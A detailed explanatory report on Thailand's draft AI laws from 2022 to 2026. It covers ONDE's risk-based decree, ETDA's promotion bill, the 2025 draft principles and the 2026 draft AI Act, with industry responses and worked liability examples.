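# Chaichana Mitrpant, ETDA and Thailand's draft AI laws since 2022

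## ETDA, Chaichana Mitrpant and the first two drafts, 2022–2023

Thailand has been trying to write a law on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022. Its government has published four texts for public comment: a draft royal decree in 2022, a bill to promote AI innovation in 2023, a set of draft principles in 2025 and a full draft AI Act in July 2026. The decree came from the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE). The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a state agency led by Chaichana Mitrpant, wrote the other three. Both bodies are part of the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, so it is easy to credit ETDA with the decree by mistake.

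### Two agencies in one ministry

ONDE (2026), a policy office, dates its founding to 16 September 2016, when the government also created the ministry, and a law of January 2017 made it the secretariat of the national commission on the digital economy. *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand* (Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, 2025) records that the cabinet approved ONDE's non-binding ethics guideline for AI in February 2021.

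ETDA works closer to business. It sets standards in areas such as digital identity, supervises companies that deal in electronic transactions, and serves as secretariat to the committee in charge of that field. Chaichana (Thais go by their given names) became its chief executive on 17 July 2020 for a four-year term, according to the Bangkok Post's *New ETDA head outlines core tasks for ecosystem*. He was still head of the agency in 2025, after that first term had ended, according to GFTN's conference listing *2025 Speakers*.

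RSA Conference's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant*, a speaker profile from his years as deputy director, lists three degrees in electrical engineering and responsibility for digital forensics and ThaiCERT, the team that responds to computer-security emergencies. He joined ETDA in 2011 as assistant to the chief executive, and as deputy he also set up a cybersecurity training centre for Southeast Asia and Japan. When he took the top job, he told the Bangkok Post that ETDA would not concentrate on control but would be "a friendly regulator that will support digital entrepreneurs", many of whom were new to the business. Neither AI draft existed yet, but the phrase describes the bill ETDA wrote three years later fairly well.

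### Decrees, Acts and the European model

The drafts of 2022 and 2023 are different kinds of law. The government issues a royal decree under powers that an existing Act of Parliament grants. A decree needs the monarch's endorsement but no vote in parliament, and Netipatalachoochote and Pailler call its enactment "straightforward and prompt". However, it can do no more than its parent Act allows. An Act takes longer because it has to pass parliament before it reaches the monarch.

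ONDE borrowed the substance of its decree from Europe's risk-based regulation, in which rules grow stricter as the possible harm from an AI system grows. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. In *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang (2024) describe the proposal's four risk levels and stress that it is not a licensing system. Systems that clearly threaten people's safety or rights pose an unacceptable risk; the standard example is social scoring, in which governments rate citizens on their behaviour. High-risk systems may go on the market once the developer has met conditions that include good-quality data, activity logs, documentation for the authorities and human oversight. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must meet a transparency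 requirement, and minimal-risk systems carry no duties.

Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang teach law at Chulalongkorn University, and their article grew out of the project that ONDE commissioned, so its reasoning is probably close to the drafters' own. They begin from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change while it is young, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and hard to change by the time the harm is plain. Their example is the internet, which its designers built as an open network without security and which attackers and fraudsters later exploited. Their answer is to assess risks early and keep assessing them.

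To find out where Thai law fell short, they sort rules by whether they apply to everyone or to one industry, and whether they act before or after harm occurs. Thailand already had general rules that act after harm occurs, such as tort and computer crime law, and various rules for single industries, but no general rule to prevent harm from AI. They argue that a decree could fill that gap with a minimum standard, and that specialised authorities could build on it: the land transport department for self-driving vehicles, the civil aviation authority for drones, and the police for face recognition. The legal basis would be the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001, which the government had already used for two decrees of 2022, one on digital platforms and one on digital identity services.

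### ONDE's draft decree of 2022

*การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย* (ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์, 2025), a Thai-language review by two researchers at the policy think tank Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), dates the work on the decree to April 2022. ONDE ran seven workshops with scholars from Chulalongkorn. It then published the draft on 18 October 2022 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published Draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems*) and held a two-day public hearing.

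The draft defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans. *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand’s Draft AI Regulation* (2023), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, lists the techniques named in the draft: machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistics, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. The definition is nearly word for word the one adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the techniques repeat those in an annex to the European proposal. Read literally, the definition is very broad, because much ordinary business software uses statistics to make predictions.

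ONDE sorted these systems into three tiers. The top tier was prohibited AI, which nobody could put into service except in limited cases. Three of the bans are clear enough: systems that influence people subliminally, social scoring, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as live face recognition on a street.

English summaries disagree about what the remaining ban covers. Tilleke & Gibbins describe it as covering systems that access sensitive personal information "like age or disabilities", and Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, wrote in 2025 of systems that process sensitive attributes. But *Thailand*, an update on the two proposals by Buranatrevedhya and Saekow of Baker & McKenzie, describes AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as disability or childhood. This last reading is much more likely, because the European proposal, which the decree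 follows closely elsewhere, would have banned systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, the same two attributes that Tilleke & Gibbins mention. The difference matters because a ban on any system that reads a person's age would cover a large share of medical and insurance software.

High-risk AI is the second tier. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow give critical infrastructure, medical devices and autonomous vehicles as examples, and ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ add surveillance and face recognition. The draft banned live identification in public but seems to have allowed other uses of the same technology under conditions. A provider of high-risk AI would have had to register with the state before offering the service, pass a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets set standards) and control the risks to people. ONDE left the detailed criteria to later regulations,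 so a company reading the draft in 2022 could not tell how much these duties would cost.

Chatbots, deepfakes and AI used for impersonation fall in the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is transparency. A provider whose system is meant to interact with people must tell them they are dealing with AI.

Foreign providers with users in Thailand would also have had to appoint a local representative and comply with the registration rules, even if they charged nothing. A small overseas developer with a free app and a few hundred Thai users might well have found it cheaper to leave the market.

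Some domestic firms would have avoided the decree's requirements, because ONDE exempted AI systems supervised by certain sectoral regulators, such as the Bank of Thailand and the Securities and Exchange Commission, if the sector's own rules on transparency and fairness were at least as strict as the decree's. The Bank of Thailand alone could then have regulated a bank's credit-scoring model, for instance. This differs slightly from what Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang wanted, which was for sector rules to add to a common set of minimum requirements. Under the exemption, those requirements no longer apply once the sector's rules are as strict.

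Buranatrevedhya and Saekow list the penalties as administrative fines, suspension of the service and orders to pay compensation. Anyone who ran a business without the required registration could also have faced criminal liability under the Electronic Transactions Act itself.

### ETDA's promotion bill of 2023

National policy had begun to move away from ONDE's approach before its hearing. On 26 July 2022 the cabinet approved an AI action plan for 2022 to 2027, which treated AI mainly as a means of economic growth. The plan's targets included at least one AI regulation by 2027, but the national AI committee had resolved at its first meeting that any legislation should be careful and should not obstruct development. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ see this as the policy change that produced ETDA's bill. If so, ONDE took its decree to the public three months after the change, and the government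 spent the following year with two drafts based on different views of the law's purpose.

ETDA's bill came out of a study by Baker & McKenzie and the law faculty of Thammasat University. Baker & McKenzie is Buranatrevedhya and Saekow's firm, so their firm helped prepare one of the two texts they compare. The study also produced two subordinate texts, one on a testing centre and one on risk assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act* says the first consultation ran from 30 March to 13 April 2023, only two weeks for a new Act. ETDA then revised the bill and held another hearing on 10 August 2023. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler date the first hearing to 11 April 2022, but the year seems to be a mistake because 11 April falls within the 2023 consultation.

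The draft decree required high-risk providers to register, while the bill let AI businesses register with ETDA in return for benefits such as advice from an "AI Clinic". (ETDA had set up a similar advisory unit, which later became the AI Governance Center, in November 2022.) A new committee for AI innovation would have made policy and standards.

The centrepiece was a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules. According to a 2023 comparison by Norton Rose Fulbright, certain laws and regulations could have been set aside for a test where ETDA thought it necessary. That partly explains why ETDA needed an Act, since a decree under the Electronic Transactions Act could hardly override other statutes. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang write that ETDA's study proposed an Act because its aims were broader, while they wanted only general preventive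 rules, for which a decree would do.

The bill provided for guidelines and methods that would let companies and public bodies exchange or sell data, which matters to developers who need it to train their systems. It would also have protected confidential information that AI developers give the state.

ETDA proposed standard contract terms for customers. Providers would have had to disclose a minimum of information to the public and avoid unfair or discriminatory clauses, and the terms would have set out what the provider was responsible for. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ also describe a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody can establish who is responsible. Judging by the published summaries, the decree had no similar fund, so ETDA's draft was more generous to victims in this respect, despite its more business-friendly name.

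The bill still addressed risk. Regulators could have published methods for assessing the risk of an AI system, drawing on ethical principles, but only as guidance. A stricter provision would have had them list AI systems that could operate only under strict supervision. The list could have extended to offshore operators with users in Thailand, who would have taken on additional duties. The longer the list, the more the bill would have resembled the decree rather than a support programme with a few safeguards. ETDA could also have ordered a provider to correct a service of inadequate quality.

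Still, the two agencies had different aims. ONDE started from what AI might do to the public and asked which systems to ban or control. ETDA focused on the data, room to experiment and legal certainty that Thai developers lacked, and treated strict control as the exception. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ judge ETDA's bill more flexible than both ONDE's decree and the European Act.

### Responses, and why neither draft became law

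AI companies were uneasy about the decree, partly because of how it would be made. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report that the Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand feared the final version would follow the ministry's preferences instead of the academic draft from the workshops. The worry makes particular sense for a decree, because parliament would have had no chance to restore what the ministry removed.

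The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, called for the agencies to coordinate in comments submitted in August 2023, the month of ETDA's second hearing. Software companies had reason to want this. With both texts in force, a foreign provider might have had to register under the decree and then consider whether to register again with ETDA for the benefits. It would also have had to check its products against both ONDE's list of high-risk AI and the bill's list of AI under strict supervision, which might not have matched. Norton Rose Fulbright was less concerned, and thought the two laws could together deliver secure, fair and standardised AI services if the authorities enforced them consistently, though that was far from certain because the two agencies had not agreed on a single draft.

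Other critics addressed substance, and their concerns differed. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler find that Thailand's approach favours business growth and has fewer safeguards for fundamental rights than Europe's, especially for high-risk systems. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ argue that an over-strict law could hold back Thai developers and leave the country dependent on foreign AI, but that a voluntary regime works only if existing law, such as the data protection Act, can keep up with new risks. They suggest a middle course of non-binding ethical principles, legal limits on high-risk uses, and specific requirements for each industry.

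It is only partly clear why the drafts stalled. Lawyers were already calling their timetable uncertain in 2023. AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), a business chamber's notice, describes a two-year lull that ended on 2 May 2025, when ETDA held a session on new draft principles. ETDA explained there that the earlier drafts had followed the European model and needed to be reconsidered in light of changes in Thai law and technology. That explanation fits the decree better than ETDA's own bill, which had not closely followed the European model. The split between the two texts probably mattered at least as much, and ETDA responded in 2025 by merging them. Meanwhile, Thailand had no AI statute. In June 2025, Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, told the Bangkok Post that the country was still relying on soft law and guidelines (Leesa-nguansuk,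 *An intelligent approach to AI governance*, 2025).

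## The draft principles of 2025 and the responses to them

When Sak spoke to the Bangkok Post, ETDA had just finished a public hearing on the draft principles, the third of Thailand's four texts. They outline what an AI law should contain, in five parts: risk rules, support for innovation, general legal principles, a regulator, and enforcement.

ETDA made a fairly mild complaint about the European model, that it needed adapting to Thai conditions. The agency does not seem to have named any European rule that it thought harmful. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the new outline drew on a gap analysis and a comparison of how other countries had handled AI. Global Law Experts, a legal directory, says critics had found the earlier drafts too broad and too burdensome. AI Singapore (2026), a research programme, reports from a roundtable that debates over Thailand's adoption of the General Data Protection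 Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had fed worries about overregulation and a wish for AI rules suited to the country.

The hearing probably closed on 23 June, though sources disagree. Digital Policy Alert has it running from 9 May to 23 June. MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025) gave 9 June as the deadline, and according to The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025), a reprint of a Bangkok Post article, the hearing did end that day. However, two of the submissions are dated later. The App Association's *(Draft) Principles of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from a trade group for small developers, is dated 18 June, and Copyright Alliance's *Public Consultation on (Draft) Principles of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), from an American group for rights holders, is dated 23 June. Presumably ETDA extended the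 original deadline by two weeks.

### Leaving the lists to regulators

The main design choice in the draft principles was to leave lists of prohibited and high-risk AI out of the Thai Act. The Act would instead empower an enforcement agency or the relevant sectoral regulators to issue the lists later as subordinate legislation. Both the European Act and ONDE's decree name banned practices in their own text. The central agency would coordinate the regulators and cover any field that had none. ETDA reasoned that a regulator understands the risks in its own industry best.

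The draft principles describe prohibited and high-risk AI in general terms. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, prohibited AI covers systems whose harm cannot be mitigated, and using one could become a crime once it was listed. High-risk AI may affect fundamental rights or public safety, but companies could still use it under strict duties.

Delegation has advantages because a regulator can usually amend a list faster than parliament can amend an Act, and the financial regulators had already started work on AI guidance. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the Securities and Exchange Commission published a framework for AI in the capital market in 2023, and the Bank of Thailand and the insurance regulator held a hearing on AI guidelines in 2025.

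However, parliament would have to vote on the Act without knowing which systems it would ban, even though the bans might carry criminal penalties. Developers could at least learn from the decree of 2022 that social scoring was banned, but they could not tell from the draft principles whether a given product would be banned, high-risk or neither. Two regulators might also classify the same face-recognition software differently, depending on whether a bank or a hospital used it.

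### Providers, deployers and the duty of care

According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, providers of high-risk AI would have to run a risk management system, such as the one in ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or the framework from the US standards institute NIST. They would also have to report serious incidents to the enforcement agency and, if based offshore, have a legal representative in Thailand. The Phuket News describes these duties as applying to AI providers in general, which would cover far more small foreign developers. The law firm's narrower version is more likely to be right, since it lists the duties under a heading for high-risk AI and a risk-based law would normally limit them to that category. If it is right, ETDA had dropped the decree's requirement that all foreign providers with Thai users appoint a representative. The firm's list also doesn't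 include registration or conformity assessment before launch, both of which the decree had required.

The risk management rule relies on a "duty of care". A provider that misses the prescribed standard may be liable for a wrongful act if the failure causes harm, but it does not automatically break the law. The court can refer to the standard when judging how careful the provider should have been.

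Suppose a company sells hospitals a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, but never sets up a risk management process. The missing process is not in itself a violation as long as nobody is harmed. But if the system sends a heart-attack patient to the back of the queue, and a proper process would have caught the fault, the patient's family can rely on the missing process in court.

This rule is lenient on small firms, which could decide for themselves how much of an ISO standard they need. It does less to prevent harm, because it has little effect until somebody has been harmed and can trace the harm to the provider. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn that a faulty model was the reason. ETDA proposed much stricter liability rules in its 2026 bill.

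Deployers of high-risk AI would have to have a person oversee the system, keep logs of its operation and make sure the input data is good quality. They would also have to notify people whose rights or interests the system may affect, and cooperate with investigations if it causes harm. A deployer could be liable if its use of the system fell below the standard of care expected of professionals. In the hospital example, the family might also have a claim against the hospital if its staff had followed the ranking without looking at the patient.

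### Copyright and the sandbox

ETDA thought that most of its measures to support innovation needed no new legislation. The measure that drew the most detailed opposition was a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works, which developers rely on to train AI models. ETDA took the idea from the EU, despite its doubts about the European model. According to the Copyright Alliance's submission, the developer must have lawful access to the work, and the exception does not cover commercial mining if the owner has expressly reserved the rights or if a licence for mining is available.

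The Copyright Alliance asked ETDA to withdraw the proposal. It argued that "lawful access" would not protect a work that somebody else had uploaded to a public website, where an AI company could scrape it, and that owners might put more of their work behind paywalls as a result. It also objected to the reservation rule, because copyright normally requires the user to ask first. It said that making owners opt out would breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids making protection depend on formalities. An opt-out also comes too late for works that a developer has already used, since removing them from a trained model is difficult.

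The practical objections to opting out are strong. A musician who reserves their rights on a personal website cannot control copies elsewhere. The group's other main claim, that the exception would undermine the market for licences, is less convincing, because commercial developers could not use the exception where a licence was available. Owners too small to offer licences, or to know that they need to reserve their rights, probably have the most to lose.

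BSA, which represents software companies, took the opposite side. Its submission of 7 June 2025 urged ETDA to include an exception for text and data mining, and asked for legal protection for creative works made with AI. IMPF's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026) asked the government not to introduce such an exception. The joint letter, dated 12 May 2026, was addressed to the culture minister and copied to Chaichana. It followed news that a working group on AI and copyright might propose an exception.

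The draft principles kept the sandbox from the promotion bill and set out liability in more detail. A company would sign an agreement with the agency in charge of the sandbox and could then test its system in real conditions. It could use personal data originally collected for another purpose, provided the AI served the public interest. A company that acted in good faith would face no penalty for harm during the experiment, but this safe harbour would not exempt it from civil liability. If a delivery robot knocked over a pedestrian during a trial, for example, the pedestrian could still sue the company for damages.

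### AI as a tool, and the rights of people affected

Under the general principles, a contract or an administrative decision could not be denied legal effect merely because AI was involved. Every act of an AI system would be attributable to a human, even if no human intervened, and developers and users could not escape liability solely by arguing that the act was unpredictable.

There is an exception for contracts, which news reports simplify. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* suggests that the exception applies whenever the responsible party could not have foreseen the AI's behaviour. Tilleke & Gibbins report a second condition, that the other party must have known, or been able to know, that something was wrong. Without this condition, a company could withdraw from almost any bad bargain that its software made. If a shop's pricing software offered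 a 30,000-baht phone for 30 baht, the shop could probably withdraw from the sale, because any buyer would recognise the mistake. If the software offered the phone for 27,000 baht, the shop would have to honour the price, because the buyer would have no reason for suspicion.

People affected by AI would gain the right to know that a system is in use, to receive an explanation of its decision and to contest the result, possibly before a human. Norton Rose Fulbright describe these rights as covering anyone subject to an AI-driven decision, but Tilleke & Gibbins report that ETDA was still considering them and might limit them to high-risk AI. With that limit, a rejected job applicant could demand an explanation only if a regulator had listed recruitment software as high-risk.

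Labelling rules would apply beyond the high-risk list. Companies that generate content with AI would have to tell consumers so, according to The Phuket News. Norton Rose Fulbright mentions possible technical measures to trace and watermark synthetic media.

### The regulator and its powers

ETDA proposed that its own AI Governance Center (AIGC) oversee the law, rather than a new regulator. The AIGC would also research AI governance, advise organisations, support sandboxes and compile figures on the country's readiness for AI. The Thaiger adds that one committee would issue policies and frameworks and another would monitor risks. Using an existing unit saves money and time. But the AIGC would be advising companies on how to adopt AI while coordinating action against those that broke the rules, and a unit that wants companies to come to it for help may be slow to punish them.

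The enforcement agency and the sectoral regulator would first jointly order a provider or deployer to stop supplying or using a prohibited or high-risk system. If the company refused and the service ran on a digital platform, the authorities could order the platform to remove or block it. If the platform did not comply, or the service did not run on one, they could work with the digital ministry to have internet providers block access within Thailand. For prohibited AI built into physical products, officials could enter premises and seize the goods.

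Blocking matters most for foreign companies, since a provider with no assets or staff in Thailand has little reason to obey a stop order. It would be less effective against a model that users can download and run on their own computers.

### Objections and official replies

The Thaiger, retelling a Bangkok Post article, reports that about 80 organisations gave feedback, including Google and Microsoft. They supported the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but doubted whether sectoral regulators were ready to supervise AI and raised concerns about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. This summary probably came from ETDA, whose adviser Sak was the official quoted in the article, so the general approval is weaker evidence of the organisations' views than the specific doubts.

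The doubt about readiness is serious because the whole design depends on these regulators. Finance was ahead, with guidelines already in place, but The Thaiger notes that the Transport Ministry's rules made no provision for autonomous vehicles. ETDA's replies only partly addressed this. The central agency would fill gaps between regulators, and Sak told Leesa-nguansuk that ETDA planned up to 50 guidelines, tools and checklists on matters such as AI procurement and job redesign. These would help organisations that use AI, but they would not give a transport official the expertise to decide which driving systems are high-risk.

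Sak argued for a non-legislative approach to sovereignty, in which Thailand would build its own AI capabilities instead of relying solely on foreign technology (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *Thailand on course to become regional AI hub*). The government planned to develop small language models for particular sectors and to buy at least 2 billion baht's worth of AI projects. Officials were also considering common guidelines for testing how well models handle Thai.

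Wisit Wisitsora-at, the ministry's permanent secretary, defended the draft in *New AI law wins government support* (Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana, 2025). He said the government was ready to support the draft, which was meant "to woo Thais to jump into the AI arena" and not to set up a barrier. He also said it would put all developers and service providers under the same rules. That is hard to reconcile with delegated lists, under which the rules could differ between industries.

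BSA met the ministry and ETDA on 7 May, two days before the hearing opened. Its June submission asked for risk-based rules that were in line with those of other countries and aimed at high-risk uses of AI. BSA (2026) says it argued in earlier submissions that risk depends on the specific use, so regulators should judge what a system does in each case rather than the technology behind it. The App Association wanted the law to place responsibility on whoever in the supply chain knows enough to reduce a risk. Its comments are mostly general principles and barely address ETDA's text.

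Thai executives were more specific. The Thaiger reported that Ratanaphon Wongnapachant of the cloud company Siam.AI supported legislation as a way to prevent misuse, while Pochara Arayakarnkul of the consultancy Bluebik warned that much would depend on how the law defined AI. Touchapon Kraisingkorn of the software company Amity proposed objective criteria for the risk lists, such as the number of users and the size of potential damage. Such criteria would partly address the weakness of delegation, because a company could estimate where it stood before any regulator acted. Touchapon also suggested lighter compliance for smaller firms, certified AI auditors, a public portal for AI incidents, and labelling that would be voluntary at first.

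Criticism from outside industry is harder to find. *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns* (Tun-atiruj, 2025) reports on experts who thought the proposals too broad, worried about privacy and objected that medium-risk AI had no safeguards. The lack of safeguards is a real gap, because the decree had a limited-risk tier for systems such as chatbots, while the draft principles had two main categories and left most other systems with little beyond the labelling duty and any rights to notice that survived. The privacy worry may stem from the sandbox rule on reusing personal data, though officials could reply that the rule applied only to AI in the public interest and, according to The Thaiger, under strict conditions.

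### The missed cabinet date

ETDA planned to submit the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. This schedule was never very realistic, because the hearing closed on 23 June, leaving about five weeks to review the comments, and Tilleke & Gibbins had reported in May that ETDA would publish a revised draft for another hearing. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the revision to continue until late 2025.

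Digital Policy Alert records no further step until 9 July 2026, when ETDA opened a hearing on a full draft AI Act, almost a year after the planned cabinet date. Meanwhile, regulators kept issuing soft law. In February 2026 the Personal Data Protection Committee released draft guidelines on using personal data in AI, which Tilleke & Gibbins describe as non-binding but a sign of how the regulator would interpret existing law.

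## The draft AI Act of July 2026 and the responses to it

ETDA's draft AI Act of 2026 leaves much to sectoral regulators, as the draft principles did. But the Act itself contains two bans and replaces the lenient duty-of-care rule with strict liability, which makes a party pay for damage without proof of intent or negligence.

Law firms disagree about when ETDA released the bill. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July, while Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026) at Baker & McKenzie give 9 July. The most likely explanation is that the text circulated for a week before the hearing opened. Tun-atiruj's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* (2026) already described a leaked or advance copy on 7 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened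 consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives the hearing dates as 9 July to 14 August.

### Reach and definitions

Section 3 applies the bill to any act that affects people in Thailand, wherever it takes place, so a foreign company would have to comply even without an office in the country. The bill exempts personal and household use, university research that an ethics committee has approved, and research and development before a product reaches users. The government could add further exemptions by royal decree.

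Section 5 defines an AI system as a computer system "developed using artificial intelligence techniques" that can produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. BSA, which sent ETDA its comments on the last day of the hearing, points out that the bill never defines those techniques, which ONDE's decree had listed. BSA proposes using the OECD's current wording, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. This seems an easy improvement, and it would exclude software that only follows fixed rules.

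The bill also imposes duties on "developers" and "platform providers" without defining either. A Thai firm that adapts an American model for its own customers could not be sure whether it was a developer, a provider or a deployer.

### Bans, high-risk AI and labels

Section 33 bans AI that manipulates people with subliminal techniques and AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. The second ban seems to be a rewording of the ban on social scoring, since a social score typically penalises people in one area of life for their conduct in another. A national committee could add further bans by announcement. Tilleke & Gibbins' summary does not mention live face recognition in public places, which ONDE would have banned, so it would probably stay legal unless the committee banned it.

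Under section 35, a system becomes high-risk only when a royal decree designates it. The decree can cover AI that affects national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport or public utilities, and the agency that supervises the field must consider the designation necessary. The list omits employment and credit, although AI that rejects job or loan applicants can do them a lot of harm. A separate decree could require companies to notify a regulator, register or obtain a licence before deploying certain systems.

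Sections 36 to 40 set out the rules for AI designated as high-risk. Providers would have to build systems that are fit for purpose, transparent, fair and under meaningful human control, and that take account of foreseeable risks. The regulator may issue guidelines in 13 areas, including bias, cybersecurity and complaint handling. Deployers would have to run a risk management system, follow the provider's instructions and assign capable people to oversee the AI. They would also have to limit the damage from incidents, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks. Section 40 would require foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a coordinator in Thailand.

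The labelling rules in sections 43 to 46 would apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Developers of systems that generate or modify images, audio or video would have to assess the risks and embed a mark that other software can read. People who publish AI-generated content would have to disclose its origin if it concerns sensitive matters, such as elections, investments, impersonation, or the properties of food and drugs. A furniture shop could probably publish an AI-generated picture of a sofa without a label. Platforms would have to offer a way to report content, verify and label AI content, and write an annual summary.

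*Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), by the regional law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, describes marking as a duty for medium-risk AI. If this is correct, ETDA has partly answered the critics who complained in 2025 that medium-risk systems had no safeguards.

The bill also keeps the regulatory sandbox and provides for data sharing through the state's Big Data Institute. Companies that follow recognised good practice could have an advantage when they apply for government investment incentives.

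### What the committee, ETDA and the courts could order

The bill would give powers to an existing committee of the prime minister. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Governance Meets Reality* (2026), it would put into statute what has so far been informal guidance under that committee. The committee could add bans and set standards for marking AI content. It would also have two powers over suppliers to state agencies and to critical information infrastructure, a category in Thai cybersecurity law that includes banks, utilities and public health.

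Sections 48 and 49 let the committee designate these suppliers as "contract-controlled" businesses and set contract terms on matters such as security, data transfers abroad and what happens when the contract ends. The law would treat these terms as part of the contract even if the parties had left them out. Section 50 lets the committee require a service to use AI that processes data inside Thailand to protect "data of national importance", a term the bill does not define.

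The bill seems to make ETDA the main enforcer, although Rajah & Tann Asia say that it does not clearly name a single regulator and expect sectoral regulators to write much of the detail. ETDA could order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures and could impose administrative fines of 1 million to 5 million baht.

Accounts differ on who could shut a system down. According to Tech for Good Institute, ETDA could suspend or block a service. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the regulator would need the minister's approval and would then have to ask a court to suspend the service or recall the product. If the provider still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to make internet providers block the system. This second account is more likely to be accurate, because BSA, which cites the bill section by section, also describes suspension and recall as court-ordered. The draft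 principles of 2025 would have let officials issue stop orders themselves. Going to court is slower, which matters if a system is hurting people, but it would let a company contest the evidence before losing its Thai business.

### A diagnostic system in a state hospital

Suppose a German company supplies a state hospital in Khon Kaen with software that runs on servers in Frankfurt and looks for tumours in chest scans. Section 3 clearly brings the company within the Act because its product affects patients in Thailand, but most of the company's duties would depend on later decisions.

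Health is one of the fields in section 35, but the software is not high-risk until a royal decree classifies it that way. The following duties would apply only after a decree. The company would have to show that the software was fit for purpose and fair, which would presumably include testing it on Thai patients, and it would need a Thai coordinator. The hospital would have to keep the logs and appoint somebody capable of overseeing the software, most likely a radiologist with authority to overrule it.

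The committee could separately put the company under contract control, because its customer is a state agency. If the committee also applied section 50 to hospital imaging, the company would have to move the processing from Frankfurt to a data centre in Thailand or give up the contract. The company might also need a licence, if another decree required one for medical AI.

The marking rule in section 43 does not need a decree, and it might surprise the company. Software that only estimates the probability of a tumour does not generate or modify an image. But if it also sharpens blurred scans, it arguably modifies them, and each sharpened scan might need a machine-readable mark. BSA wants the rule limited to content aimed at consumers, which would remove this problem.

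A fault in the software might make it miss a tumour, leaving the patient untreated for a year. Section 62 makes parties jointly liable for damage regardless of intent or negligence, but according to BSA, the damage must arise from a violation of the Act. The patient would therefore need to show that somebody had broken a rule, such as the provider's duty to supply a system fit for purpose, but not that anybody had been careless.

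If a decree had designated the software as high-risk, the company would probably have to pay. The hospital might be liable as well, even if its staff had done everything right. BSA reads the section as imposing liability regardless of a party's role, and finds it unclear whether a deployer that met its own duties under section 37 would be protected when the provider is at fault. If joint liability has its usual meaning, the patient could claim the full amount from the hospital, which is easier to sue than a company in Germany, and leave the hospital to recover the money from the company.

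Without a decree, the patient would be in a much weaker position, because the company would have had no high-risk duties to violate. The patient would probably have to rely on ordinary civil law and prove fault. The patient's claim could therefore depend on whether the health authorities had asked for a designation in time.

The available defences would probably be of little help to either the company or the hospital. Tilleke & Gibbins lists three: force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. BSA counts only two and does not name them. All three are probably in the draft, so the section may put two of them in one numbered item.

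### BSA's objections

BSA's members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which would either have to comply with the Act themselves or have customers who must. BSA supports risk-based regulation in general but asks ETDA to delete or rewrite most of the provisions that would cost its members money.

BSA objects that section 33 would let the committee ban "other risks" without any criteria. The argument for such a power is speed, as it was for the delegated lists of 2025, but speed does not explain why the bill sets no criteria. BSA would prefer to delete the whole prohibited category, which goes much further than its argument requires. Its second choice is a closed list with regular reviews. A middle option would be to keep the committee's power but require a finding of serious harm and a public hearing before each new ban.

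BSA fears that each regulator will designate high-risk AI systems in its own way. A decree that covered all AI in hospitals, for example, would treat software that detects cyberattacks the same as software that detects cancer. BSA proposes one central list of specific uses, such as decisions about hiring, credit, healthcare and housing. The list would narrow the bill in some respects, but it would also protect job and loan applicants, whom section 35 seems to leave out.

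A central list would still let ETDA draw on sectoral expertise, as it wants to, because a health regulator could propose specific uses for the list. BSA objects that the same AI capability might be high-risk in one sector and not in another. This objection weakens its case somewhat, because if risk depends on use, as BSA itself says, classifying the capability differently across sectors is often right. For example, an image classifier should face stricter rules when it sorts X-rays than when it sorts holiday photos.

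BSA wants section 50 removed. It argues that keeping data in Thailand does not make it safer, and that security software needs to compare threats across customers in many countries. This is persuasive for security software, which might miss an attack on a Thai hospital if it had no data on the same attack in Singapore, but less so for the tumour software, which can read a scan just as well on a server in Bangkok. Rajah & Tann Asia ranks Thailand's data centre market fourth in Southeast Asia, so large suppliers could probably find the capacity, though a small one might decide that a single hospital was not worth the expense.

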